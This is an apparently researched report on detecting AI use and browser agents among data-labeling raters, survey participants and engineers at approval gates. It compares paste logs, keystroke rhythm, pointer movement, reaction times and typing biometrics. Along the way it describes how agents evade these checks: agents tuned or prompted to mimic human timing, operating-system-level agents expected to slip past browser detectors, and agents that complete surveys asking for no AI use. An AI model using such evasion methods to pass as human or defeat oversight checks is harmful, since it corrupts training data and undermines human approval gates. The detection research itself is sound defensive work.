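Speed is also a doubtful sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 28 told Velutharambath and colleagues that they relied on unusually fast completion to spot them. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

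### Workers who do better with AI

People who cheat by using AI can score higher than those who don't, so managers may miss them if they look for bad work. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, participants flagged for AI use outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size puts the average flagged person above about 93% of the others. A company that kept its highest-scoring raters and dismissed the lowest would therefore be selecting for AI use.

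The same people answered questionnaires less consistently, which suggests that they took less care when a chatbot wasn't doing the work. Similarly, Xu and Malkin found that only 67.4% of the people they flagged passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the other participants, although all the chatbots they tried answered it correctly. They suspect that the flagged participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the other questions themselves. However, 41 of the 46 people flagged came from Mechanical Turk, so the gap may be due more to the platform than to AI use.

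Undetected cheating can weaken a study even when it raises scores. In simulations from the 928-participant study, the measured effect of an experiment shrank by up to 10% when 9% of participants cheated undetected. That would make sense if people who paste a chatbot's answers hardly respond to the experimental treatment. A smaller effect lowers statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The sample needed to restore power grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a 10% loss alone requires 1/0.9², or about 1.23 times as many participants. In the simulations, the increase was up to 30%, presumably because the unusually high scores also make the data noisier.

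### Asking people not to, and blocking pastes

In their follow-up on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 workers among nine versions of the summary task. Some versions asked workers not to use AI, and some showed the abstract as an image or blocked pasting. The classifier's estimate of AI use was 27.6% with no measures, 24.0% with a direct request alone, and about 16% with a direct request and either obstacle.

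When workers had been told not to use AI, the summaries that the classifier labeled as human retained 6.2% fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. The instruction may have discouraged people. Or the classifier may have missed AI help in some of the "human" summaries from the other groups, in which case the instruction didn't make anyone write worse. AI-labeled summaries did retain more keywords overall, 40.1% against 31.2% for human-labeled ones.

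Xu and Malkin's request on Prolific cut suspected use from 8% (four people) to zero, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they tried to block copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. No keystroke data came with 13.7% of responses, probably because those participants had tampered with the page's script. The fall in suspected use from 83.7% to 27.5% is not a fair measure of the effect of blocking, because blocking disabled the copy-and-paste rules and the researchers had to judge the answers by eye.

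The main argument against blocking pasting, which Veselovsky and colleagues also make, is that it prevents some AI use but removes the best evidence of it. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and monitoring it. This seems right for raters too, who often have a good reason to paste a sentence from the answer they are criticizing.

### Agents that fill in the page

All this assumes that a person moves text between a chatbot and the page. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of browser agents among their participants in 2025, so they ran their own trials in February 2026. They tested agents from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Perplexity on three versions of the survey with three prompts, running each combination ten times.

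Gemini refused in all 90 of its runs, while Claude completed 35 surveys and Perplexity 28. Claude refused every survey that asked people not to use AI, and Perplexity completed only 7 of 30. Claude disclosed AI use in 34 of its 35 completed surveys and Perplexity in 27 of 28, whereas Operator had always claimed to be human a year earlier. A user might still instruct an agent to lie.

The two agents also left different traces. Perplexity's text registered as pastes, which the ordinary rules would catch, and the agent got stuck where the page blocked pasting. Claude's text registered as neither pastes nor keystrokes. A check for pastes alone would have missed it, but comparing keystrokes with answer length would have flagged it, since 400 characters appeared without any keystrokes. An agent that generated plausible keystrokes would pass both checks. Xu and Malkin found no sign of such tools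 in use, but Westwood had already designed the synthetic respondent to imitate human input.

### Retyped answers

A person can defeat the same checks by reading a chatbot's answer off a phone and typing it in. Xu and Malkin doubt that many would bother, because they think retyping saves no time over writing one's own answer. But the essays that Crossley and colleagues collected suggest that it does. People who composed an essay spent nearly 17 minutes in pauses of two seconds or more, while people who copied one spent about eight and a half. A rater who doesn't know enough to write the critique has an even stronger reason to retype a chatbot's answer.

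Retyping a text leaves a different rhythm from composing one. Someone composing stops to think before a sentence and goes back to delete and insert, while someone copying moves steadily forward and tends to pause in the middle of a word or just after it, perhaps to look back at the source. In Crossley's data, people who were composing deleted 115 words on average and inserted 308 characters into text they had already written, compared with 17 words and 11 characters for people who were copying. A model trained on 65 such measures misclassified 3 of 300 test essays.

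That 99% accuracy was measured under favorable conditions. The essays were long, the copyists reproduced them word for word, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Crossley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar method was only 78% accurate on texts of about 650 characters, where always guessing "composed" would have been right 55% of the time. A 400-character critique provides even less data.

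People who cheat may also reword as they type. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had students answer questions unaided and then with ChatGPT. One group retyped ChatGPT's answers and another paraphrased them. The best F1 was about .91 for retyped answers and .87 for paraphrased ones. On paraphrased answers, the best model missed about 17% of the assisted writing and flagged about 17% of the honest writing. If 9% of raters were paraphrasing a chatbot, only about a third of that model's flags would be correct.

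The models also transferred poorly. When Mehta and colleagues trained one on two older typing datasets and tested it on their students, it misclassified 1% of one kind of writing and 95% of the other. Its F1 of .72 is possible only if the 95% error rate was for honest writing, which means it flagged nearly all the writing as dishonest. The two models that did best on retyped text also needed 1,000 keystrokes at a time, so a developer would have to pool several critiques before testing a rater. Both misclassified artificially generated timings more than 93% of the time until the researchers trained them on examples of the same forgery.

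In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) compares pauses during composing and copying. People who are composing tend to pause longer before difficult words and constructions because they are working them out as they type. The correlation between difficulty and pause length is about .35 to .55 for composing and below .15 for copying. A classifier that used this correlation and six other measures reached an AUROC of .83.

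Condrey, who works for a company in this field, argues that the pattern is hard to fake because the right pauses depend on the text's content. But the .83 figure combines several kinds of cheating, and Condrey reports that the method does much better on plain pasting, so it must do worse on some of the others. The method also works best on long documents. Condrey calculates high statistical power for texts of more than 1,500 words, about twenty times the length of a 400-character critique.

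Condrey lists people such a test might misjudge, including slow typists, people writing in a second language, users of screen readers and people with motor impairments. Labeling companies recruit internationally, so second-language writers may be a large share of their raters. Thresholds set on English typing may not suit other scripts, though *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) has begun to test the approach in Korean. The same timings can also identify who is typing, but that is a different problem from detecting whether the person is composing.

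Even a perfect test of whether raters composed their own explanations would not show whether they made the judgments themselves. A rater can ask a chatbot which of two answers is better, close the window and explain the verdict in their own words. The typing record would then contain the pauses and revisions of real composing, even though the chatbot made the judgment.

### Ratings and multiple-choice labels

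Much of the work in a labeling pipeline involves no writing. A labeler can pick the better of two answers, or choose "harmful" from a list, with a single click. These tasks produce no keystrokes to compare with the length of the submitted text and no revisions to examine.

The remaining records are mostly of copying and window switching. It is suspicious when a rater copies the prompt and both answers, leaves the page for a minute and then clicks. But a conscientious rater also leaves the page to check a fact, and may copy a sentence into a search engine to do it. A rule against leaving the page would penalize careful work and still miss anyone who photographed the screen.

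The people Xu and Malkin flagged answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether a chatbot had supplied those opinions or the participants had clicked without reading.

A developer can ask raters for written reasons, as OpenAI does with the critiques in Project Lily, and log how they write them. The log is only indirect evidence about how the rater chose the rating. A rater who judged the answers carefully but had a chatbot phrase the explanation would be wrongly suspected, while one who adopted the chatbot's verdict and wrote the explanation themselves would go unnoticed. The developer also has to pay for the time raters spend writing, so it may make sense to ask for reasons on only a sample of ratings.

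An engineer at an approval gate types nothing. The page can record that the request was in the active window when the engineer clicked "approve", but the engineer may have been looking at another screen.

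## Pointer movement and reaction times

Even when a rater or an engineer answers with a single click, the pointer usually has to move to the button first. An ordinary web page can record each new pointer position, when the mouse button is pressed and released, and any scrolling. These records are evidence that a person is present, but little evidence that they worked out the answer themselves, because a rater who clicks on whatever a chatbot recommended moves the mouse much like any other rater.

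### How an agent's click differs from a person's

*AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research*, a white paper from CloudResearch, which sells survey tools and fraud detection, describes human pointer movements that curve, overshoot the target and correct by looping back in a small hook. Agents' pointers tend to follow a nearly straight line or a curve that is too smooth.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, measure the shape of a path by its efficiency:

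movement efficiency = straight-line distance from start to end / distance actually traveled

Path straightness is the straight-line distance between a pointer's start and end points divided by the distance it traveled, so a perfectly straight path scores 1. The people in the data averaged about 0.55, so a pointer that ended up 600 pixels from its starting point had typically traveled about 1,090 pixels.

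Many AI agents leave no pointer path to measure. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They ran seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, about 1,000 times each, and had 56 students do the same tasks. The students' pointers produced a continuous stream of position reports, while the agents' pointers produced a single report at the button, immediately before the click.

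The table combines these findings with figures from Choudhary and colleagues.

| Measurement | People | Agents operating a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Path shape | Curves and corrections | Straight, too smooth or absent |
| Event rate (movement reports per second) | About 15 while solving a CAPTCHA | Close to zero |
| Movement just before a click | A continuous stream | One report at the button, or none |
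| Time the mouse button stays down | About 110 milliseconds, varying by about 30 | Under 2 milliseconds |
| Gaps between actions | Irregular | Long while the model computes, then a quick burst |

Scrolling and typing also distinguished the agents from people. The agents scrolled in jumps, and three of the seven pasted their text. Three others typed with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, far faster than any person can type.

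However, a click without pointer movement doesn't prove that an agent made it. People also produce such clicks when they tap a touchscreen or tab to a button and press Enter. A company that treated these clicks as proof would flag people who can't use a mouse.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the students and all seven agents. Using only movement, typing and scrolling, it reached an F1 of .9994 on new sessions of the same tasks. Cloudflare's free bot protection blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which probably identified itself. A rater who is secretly using an agent has no reason to choose one that does this.

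### Traces of the automation software

Choudhary and colleagues compared sessions by humans, older kinds of bot and agents. The human sessions came from a public collection of more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs. The researchers simulated 5,000 sessions by older kinds of bot, drawing each measurement from a range based on earlier research. For the agent sessions, they recorded Claude 1,025 times as it did ten browser tasks, such as filling in forms, logging in and reading Wikipedia.

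They first trained four detectors to tell people from bots, as most commercial systems do, and then ran them on the agent sessions. With only two classes, the detectors had to label each agent as either a person or a bot. Three of them classified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth classified none as human.

Choudhary and colleagues call the fourth detector's success coincidental because it relied on missing scroll and movement events, which are not specific to agents. This seems a little unfair, since their own improved detectors rely on much the same missing events. They also regard the failures as independent of how they simulated the bots. But the detectors learned to distinguish bots from humans using those simulated bots, so more realistic ones might have led to different percentages.

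To fix this, they added agents as a third class in training. They trained three kinds of model on ten different random samples each, and in every run the model recognized all of the agent sessions it had not trained on, about 154 per run. The paper also reports no misses in 22,990 predictions, but this counts 2,299 sessions ten times each, and in every run the model had already trained on hundreds of them.

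The researchers had expected the gaps to matter most, because an agent pauses while the model reads the page and plans, then acts quickly. But when they removed measurements one at a time, they could drop every gap measurement without missing a single agent. Two measurements were enough to catch all the agents without mistaking a person or bot for one: the event rate and the variation in how long the button stayed down. (One other measurement also caught every agent by itself, but only because the detector that used it called everyone an agent.)

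Choudhary and colleagues conclude that they are detecting the automation software rather than the model's reasoning. Claude controlled the browser through Playwright, a tool that lets a program issue commands such as "click this button". Such a command produces a click without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse sends. If they are right, a more capable model using the same software would be just as easy to detect, but a software update could remove the differences they detect without any change to the model.

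The model does leave some traces of its own. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search Wikipedia and shop on Amazon using identical automation software, then trained a classifier to identify the model behind each session. Its F1 averaged about .75 over four sets of tasks, compared with about .07 for guessing, and reached .96 for the most easily identified model on one set. The most useful clues were how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied.

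This is compatible with Choudhary and colleagues' findings. The pauses carry information about the model, but agents' and people's clicks differ so much that a detector doesn't need that information to tell them apart. Lugoloobi's study included no people, so it can't show how well pauses alone would separate the two. The timing also depends heavily on the automation tool. A classifier trained on sessions from one tool did little better than chance on sessions from another.

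A developer might still want to know which model is behind a suspicious account, since ratings are especially worthless if they come from the model being trained. But the classifier could identify only models in its own training data. It was only moderately good at detecting that a model was unfamiliar, with an AUROC above .60 for most models, where .50 is chance.

### People who read and agents outside the browser

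Choudhary's human data came only from CAPTCHA solving, which is a poor match for rating chatbot answers. Someone solving a CAPTCHA moves the mouse almost constantly, while a rater may leave it still for a minute to read. The rater's rate of mouse events would then be much closer to an agent's.

The researchers saw part of this problem. CAPTCHA sessions contain no typing or scrolling, so a detector could have identified agents merely by whether they typed. When the researchers removed the measurements that depended on such differences, the detectors still caught every agent. But they kept the event rate, which also depends on the task. The recording methods differed too. The human dataset sampled the pointer at a fixed rate, typically 240 times a second, whereas the agent recordings were lists of browser events, so some of the measured difference between people and agents may come from the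 recorders.

Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by giving students and agents the same tasks on the same website, and the two groups still looked very different. But when they trained their classifier on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 fell to between .63 and .80. When they added technical details of each visitor's browser, it stayed between .93 and .97. In some errors, the classifier may have confused one agent with another, so these scores don't show how many agents passed as human. Even so, a labeling company should collect new examples for each type of task, and from a wider group than undergraduates.

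All of Choudhary's agents reached the page through the browser's own automation interface. The researchers predict that other tools using this interface will leave similar traces, but they did not test any. Wang's results give the prediction some support, because all seven agents jumped to their targets, including a browser extension, two complete browsers and a tool with its own connection to the automation interface.

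Some agents instead operate the whole computer and send clicks through the operating system, so the browser handles them much like clicks from a real mouse. Choudhary and colleagues did not test such agents but expect that they would probably evade the detector. These agents might still move the pointer too smoothly or click too regularly, but the detector's perfect score was based on a different signal, so it is not evidence of how well those patterns would distinguish agents from people.

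This gap matters most at the approval gate, where the agent under supervision may already control the engineer's computer. The gate also provides very little data, because an approval can consist of one short movement and a click. Wang's classifier needed about three minutes of behavior to reach its best performance, or one minute with the browser details.

### Prolific's comparison of seven methods

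Prolific tested pointer tracking against other checks. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a survey that 125 people and five agents completed, with 25 runs per agent. Four agents were commercial products, and Prolific's engineers had built the fifth to avoid detection.

| Method | Agents flagged | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's own bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Three visual illusions and puzzles | 100% | 29% |
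| reCAPTCHA score, with a cutoff of 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

People averaged 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made 6 to 10. Gordon warns that no single cutoff would suit every survey, since the number of movements depends on what each page requires. Gordon also does not mention choosing the cutoff on a separate set of sessions, so mouse tracking may be somewhat less accurate on a new survey.

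The 125 participants had the highest approval ratings on Prolific, so they were likely to be genuine but also unusually experienced. New or careless participants might trigger more false alarms. These rates also depend heavily on the details of the test. The rate for visual puzzles was 29%, while the six traps in *Brief Commentary* flagged only 4.1% of people on the same platform.

Prolific's own check, which had a perfect score and beat every other method, looks for signs of an automated environment. Prolific has not published how the check works, so the score is not evidence for pointer tracking in particular.

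### From accuracy to flags

Mouse tracking has 94% sensitivity and a 4% false positive rate, but when agents are rare, most of the sessions it flags are human. The table applies these rates to 10,000 sessions with agents making up either 1% or 16% of them, which are close to the shares that Prolific's bot check later flagged on different platforms.

| Share of agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
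|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 of 100 | 396 of 9,900 | 94 / 490 = 19% |
| 16% | 1,504 of 1,600 | 336 of 8,400 | 1,504 / 1,840 = 82% |

With the same test accuracy, a manager who removed everyone flagged would remove about four people for every agent if 1% of those tested were agents, but more than four agents for every person if 16% were.

A test with a 4% false positive rate can't distinguish a platform where agents make up 1% of sessions from one with no agents. It would flag about 4.9% of sessions on the first and 4.0% on the second, so a small error in the assumed false positive rate would hide the difference.

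Prolific's bot check seems to avoid this problem, because it flagged none of the people in the test. (Gordon later put their number at 124.) But a clean result from 124 people leaves room for errors. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms among *n* people is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If the false positive rate *f* were 2.4%, the chance of flagging none of the *n* = 124 people would be about 5%. The usual convention rules out only rates that would give such a result less than 5% of the time, so a rate of up to about 2.4% is still possible. At that rate, on a platform where 1% of users are agents, the check would flag more than two people for every agent, even if it caught every agent.

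The same calculation for the 125 agent sessions gives a miss rate of up to 2.4%, but only for those five agents, because running one agent 25 times reveals little about an agent of a different design. If the five were a random sample of all agent designs, and the check caught all five, as many as 45% of designs could still escape it. At that rate, the chance of catching all five would be about 5% (0.55⁵). The five agents weren't a random sample, so the share that escapes could be even higher.

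### How many agents are there?

Prolific then used its check in the survey of sample providers that Retraction Watch reported on. The study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, covered 5,200 respondents under 13 recruitment conditions on 10 platforms. It reports AI agent prevalence of 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform.

These low figures are better evidence of a low false positive rate than the earlier test was. If the check flags at most 1% of everyone on a platform, it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of the people there. The figures are much weaker evidence that agents are rare, because an agent the check misses looks the same in the results as a person.

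Gordon's team also gave the survey to three chatbots, which did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. This supports the view that the poor responses flagged on Mechanical Turk came from older scripts. A labeling company would want to exclude both scripts and AI agents, but a script that answers at random is easier to catch by other means.

Westwood, who declined an invitation to work on the study, objects to Prolific's financial stake in the result and to the secrecy of its check. Two authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The others are academics who said the company had not paid them for their contributions.

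The findings could still be correct despite this objection, but no independent group has replicated them with the same check. In the closest comparison, tests by Zhang and colleagues flagged between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms. Even the lowest rate is well above the 1% or less that Prolific's check flagged outside Mechanical Turk. This may be because Zhang's tests can also catch a person who pastes text or looks up an answer, while Prolific's check looks for automation. Wang and colleagues, who have published all their data, independently support the narrower claim that agents and people move a pointer differently.

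*The Bots Have Arrived* (Robinson) also reports that CloudResearch found fully autonomous agents in its survey traffic for the first time, but at less than 0.1% of the total. Most were crude, but a handful were sophisticated and expensive. CloudResearch keeps its detection methods secret, and its count excludes any agents those methods missed.

In CloudResearch's own test on about 500 agent and 500 human sessions, its system caught every agent and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of people. If one session in a thousand is an agent, a 1% false positive rate would flag about ten people for every agent. At that rate, a company needs a second check before it accuses anyone.

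### The Bot Olympics

CloudResearch's public contest, *The Bot Olympics*, could give outsiders better evidence. It offers $50,000 to anyone who builds an agent that passes CloudResearch's detection systems. A research team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is to mix 500 verified people with 500 agent sessions, without telling the companies being tested which are which, and publish the detection and false positive rates. CloudResearch plans to repeat the contest about every three months, because a detector that works against today's agents may fail against the next ones.

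According to the mid-2026 announcement, the first results were due within weeks. In a July 2026 talk, also called *The Bot Olympics*, Paris of CloudResearch still listed the first round as under way and gave no figures. MIT and CloudResearch do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

If none of 500 people were wrongly flagged, the false positive rate could be at most about 0.6%, down from 2.4%. An unclaimed prize would be less informative, because someone who had built an undetectable agent to make money from surveys might keep it secret, since entering the contest would help the companies learn to catch it. CloudResearch would still treat an unclaimed prize as strong public evidence that such agents don't yet exist, by analogy with the magician James Randi's unclaimed million-dollar prize for proof of paranormal powers.

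### Reaction times

Psychologists who run experiments online look for signs of agents in reaction times, the delays between a stimulus and the response. Human reaction times usually have a lopsided distribution, because a person can be much slower than average but only a little faster. They are also autocorrelated, meaning slow responses tend to come in runs, for instance when attention drifts.

In a 2026 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues used such patterns to suggest that bots might already have entered one of their datasets from Prolific. Chetverikov replied that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), Van der Stigchel and colleagues, now joined by Özüdoğru, agreed that their markers could not establish the presence of bots. They maintained their main warning,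 though, and supported it with videos in which bots they had created through prompting alone completed three standard experiments.

The two sides now agree that strange timing is poor evidence of an agent. The remaining question is whether normal timing is good evidence of a person, as a labeling company would assume if it used reaction times to clear its raters.

*An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* (Huskey, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why that inference is risky. In this test, a participant sees a row of arrows and presses a key to show which way the middle one points. Some trials begin with a cue that signals when or where the arrows will appear. In some trials, the other arrows point the opposite way from the middle one. Subtracting average reaction times gives three scores: how much a warning speeds up the response (alerting), how much knowing the location speeds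 it up (orienting) and how much the conflicting arrows slow it down (executive control).

The agent took the test on a live website and got 95.8% of its responses right. Its scores were 65.1, 52.1 and 72.6 milliseconds, all within published human norms. The researchers also compared it with 796 people who took the same version at three universities. The skew of its reaction times was 0.77 standard deviations below the human average, well within the normal range. It was even closer to average on a measure of how far the times departed from a bell curve.

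The agent's autocorrelation was still too high, and occasional detection failures split its reaction times into two clusters. The researchers had also revised the agent seven times, studying its output each time and tailoring it to this experiment. They think this much effort makes widespread use unlikely in the near term for complex reaction-time tasks, although less effort will be needed as tools improve.

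Combining measurements works better than relying on any one of them. In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an agent complete a reading task in which participants build a sentence by choosing between two words at each step. The agent's average speed and accuracy closely resembled people's, but it slowed down too much at the ends of sentences and did not slow down at a grammatically difficult point where people do.

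Link and colleagues first trained a detector only on people, so that it would flag anything unusual. It caught every agent, but only 35% of its flags were correct. The rest fell on people with unusual timing, which illustrates Chetverikov's objection. When the researchers added a second detector trained on both people and agents, the combination made no errors. They then told the agent which human patterns to imitate, and the detector still caught 90% of the agent data without flagging any people. Deliberate imitation got no agent past the three-class detectors of Choudhary and colleagues, but neither result shows how well imitation would work against other detectors.

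Most of these methods need many short responses to similar items. A rater who labels hundreds of images an hour provides roughly this kind of data, and a developer could check whether the rater slows down on images that other people find difficult. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes minutes, and the time depends on the length of the text, the rater's knowledge and any interruptions. Establishing a pattern would take weeks of ratings, and an agent that waited a plausible time before each click might match it. At an approval gate, there may be only one response time, which is too little data to calculate a distribution or autocorrelation.

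## Typing rhythm, face and liveness checks

Bot-detection tests can show that a rater is human but not which human, so a company also has to verify that the person working is the one who enrolled. This is harder than detecting someone who stole a password, because the account's real owner is often cooperating with the impostor.

### Rented and sold accounts

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts for AI-training work. The accounts were at CrowdGen, Prolific and Outlier, which belongs to the data-labeling company Scale AI. Outlier's pay depends on the worker's country, so someone in Kenya who works on a Canadian account earns Canadian rates, and the account's owner takes a share without doing any of the work.

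The reporters used a Romanian alias to advertise for stand-ins, offering 40% of the account's earnings. One applicant called this "not bad" but said the owner of a Canadian account was paying him 50%. Using a Spanish alias, they let a contact with a Kenyan phone number start opening an Outlier account in that name, but stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. If a real resident of Spain had uploaded their own ID, even a perfect identity check would have accepted it, because both the document and the person would have been genuine.

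Nobody knows how many ratings come from stand-ins. The Spanish alias's contact boasted of ten new accounts a day, and another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his, but both had something to sell and may have exaggerated. One seller took $100 from the reporters and never handed over an account. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also monitors behavior in real time. It did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work.

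Survey platforms had the same trade earlier. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Litman's team found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs. The team also showed respondents pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal. Of the respondents with a record of poor data, 96% gave the Indian name. Such a question can expose someone working from the wrong country, but not a relative using the account holder's login at home.

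### How typing-rhythm recognition works

The log of key presses that helps to show whether someone composed a text can also help to show who typed it. González, Stragapede and colleagues (2024), in *Type2Branch*, use two timings for each key:

hold time = moment of release − moment of press

gap time = moment of press − moment the previous key was pressed

At enrollment, the person types several samples. The software stores a template, which in the simplest systems is the average of each timing and how much it usually varies. When someone later types the same text, the software calculates how far the new timings are from the template. One common distance score, which Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, use as their baseline, divides each difference by the usual variation and adds up the results:

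distance = sum of (|new timing − template average| / usual variation)

Here is an invented example for the word "the", in milliseconds.

| Timing | Template average | Usual variation | Owner today | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold "t" | 100 | 10 | 105 | 80 |
| Hold "h" | 90 | 10 | 84 | 110 |
| Hold "e" | 95 | 10 | 98 | 85 |
| Gap "t" to "h" | 140 | 20 | 150 | 190 |
| Gap "h" to "e" | 120 | 20 | 114 | 100 |
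| **Distance** | | | **2.2** | **8.5** |

Finally, the company sets a threshold. With a threshold of 5, the software would accept the owner and reject the stand-in.

Checking typing rhythm suits passwords better than the new text raters write in each critique, because a password is the same every time. Research on typing rhythm goes back to the 1970s and at first dealt only with fixed text, according to *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2021). *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) describes an early system by Monrose and Rubin that identified people correctly 90% of the time on fixed text and 23% on free text.

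Newer systems use a neural network that converts a passage of typing into a list of numbers. Training moves the numbers for passages by the same person closer together and those for passages by different people further apart, regardless of what they typed. The system scores a new passage by the distance between its numbers and those of the enrollment passages.

### Moving the threshold

A strict threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users, and a lenient one accepts more of both. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. Researchers use it to compare systems with a single number.

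The largest public benchmark is *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024). Its desktop test covers 15,000 people, none of them in the training data. Each person's template came from five sentences of about 50 keystrokes, and the systems had to recognize the person from one more sentence. The best entry, González's Type2Branch, had an equal error rate of 3.33%.

The benchmark also reports Type2Branch's errors at other thresholds. Suppose a labeling company has 1,000 accounts, stand-ins are using 50 of them, and the company tests one sentence from every account.

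| Impostors accepted | Genuine people rejected | Stand-ins flagged (of 50) | Owners flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51% | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 3.33% | 3.33% | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| 1% | 11.96% | 49.5 | 114 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 44.17% | 49.95 | 420 | 11% |

A bank might want one of the lower rows for its login, since a single impostor can empty an account and a customer who is wrongly rejected can try again. The top row is best for a labeling company, because moving to the second row catches only about three more stand-ins and wrongly flags about 27 more owners.

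González and colleagues also report an equal error rate of 0.77% with a separate threshold for each person. That figure is too optimistic for practical use because they calculated each person's threshold from the same 30 scores on which they measured the errors. Twenty of those scores came from known impostors, and a company enrolling a new rater has no such scores.

### Eight weeks later

Everyone in the benchmark typed all their sentences in one sitting on one device, but a rater may work for months, change keyboards and type differently when tired.

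Parkinson and colleagues measured how a template's age affects error rates. They had 85 people type 40 passwords of 6 to 12 characters, four times a week for eight weeks, and compared four recognition methods. Equal error rates ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% when the template and the new sample came from the same week, and from 25.5% to 37.1% when they were seven weeks apart. At an error rate of 25.5%, the company in the example would flag 37 stand-ins and 242 owners.

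Passwords are much shorter than critiques, and the neural networks in this study trained on about 51 people, compared with up to 115,120 for the benchmark. The starting error rates are therefore little evidence of how well the methods would work on raters. Their steady rise is more worrying because it occurred with all four methods.

A company can update its templates as people's typing changes. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.77% for a model that tracks these gradual changes. But its data came from 133 people who typed the same 16-character phrase in an average of 57 sessions each, a far more repetitive task than rating work. Software that updates templates automatically may also add the typing of a stand-in who passes a lenient threshold, and then accept that person more easily the next time.

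Results also vary across other typing datasets. González and colleagues adapted Type2Branch to several older datasets and tested it on ten people from each. Even with a separate threshold for each person, the error rates ranged from about 1.6% to 9.1%. The highest was on a dataset of free typing, which is closest to what raters do. Ten people are too few for a precise figure, though.

None of these impostors was trying to type like someone else. González and colleagues cite studies in which artificial keystroke timings fooled typing-rhythm checks at significant rates, and they know of no public dataset of people trained to imitate another typist. A stand-in who pastes every answer leaves no rhythm to compare, so the company should treat missing keystrokes as missing evidence, not as a pass.

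Comparing typing records across accounts might also expose one person working on dozens of them, and it doesn't require a trustworthy template. However, the number of comparisons can be huge. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) refers to agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors. With 10,000 accounts, there are about 50 million pairs to compare, so a false match rate of 0.1% would produce about 50,000 false links. Longer typing samples would reduce that number, but an investigator would still want other evidence, such as shared payment details.

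### Recognizing people by their pointer

Pointer recognition follows the same steps but uses speed, direction and curvature instead of key timings. *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (2022) lists an older system with an average equal error rate of 18.8% on ten people. It also describes a test in which two early methods made more errors when the enrollment and test data came from different devices.

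Li, Devlen and Hou (2026), in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, turned each run of 125 pointer positions into an image and trained image-recognition networks to tell users apart. Their best equal error rates on four public datasets of 10 to 28 people ranged from 0.59% to 12.70%.

The lowest error rate is the least informative because it came from 21 people who used their own computers, and the images included the pointer's position on the screen. When the images left out position, the best error rate on the same dataset rose to 2.41%, so the network had probably learned something about each person's screen or habitual windows as well as how they moved the pointer. For that dataset and two others, Li and colleagues also trained on the first two thirds of each session and tested on the rest, so the tests involved no change of day or device.

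The 12.70% error rate is closer to the problem of rented accounts because it came from a dataset with separate test sessions in which impostors appeared under another user's identity. When Li and colleagues instead used other users' ordinary sessions as the impostor data, the error rate was 5.21%. They consider it impractical to decide from a single run of 125 positions and recommend averaging several. A few pages of a rater's work would supply enough movement for this, but a single approval would not.

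### Face matching and liveness

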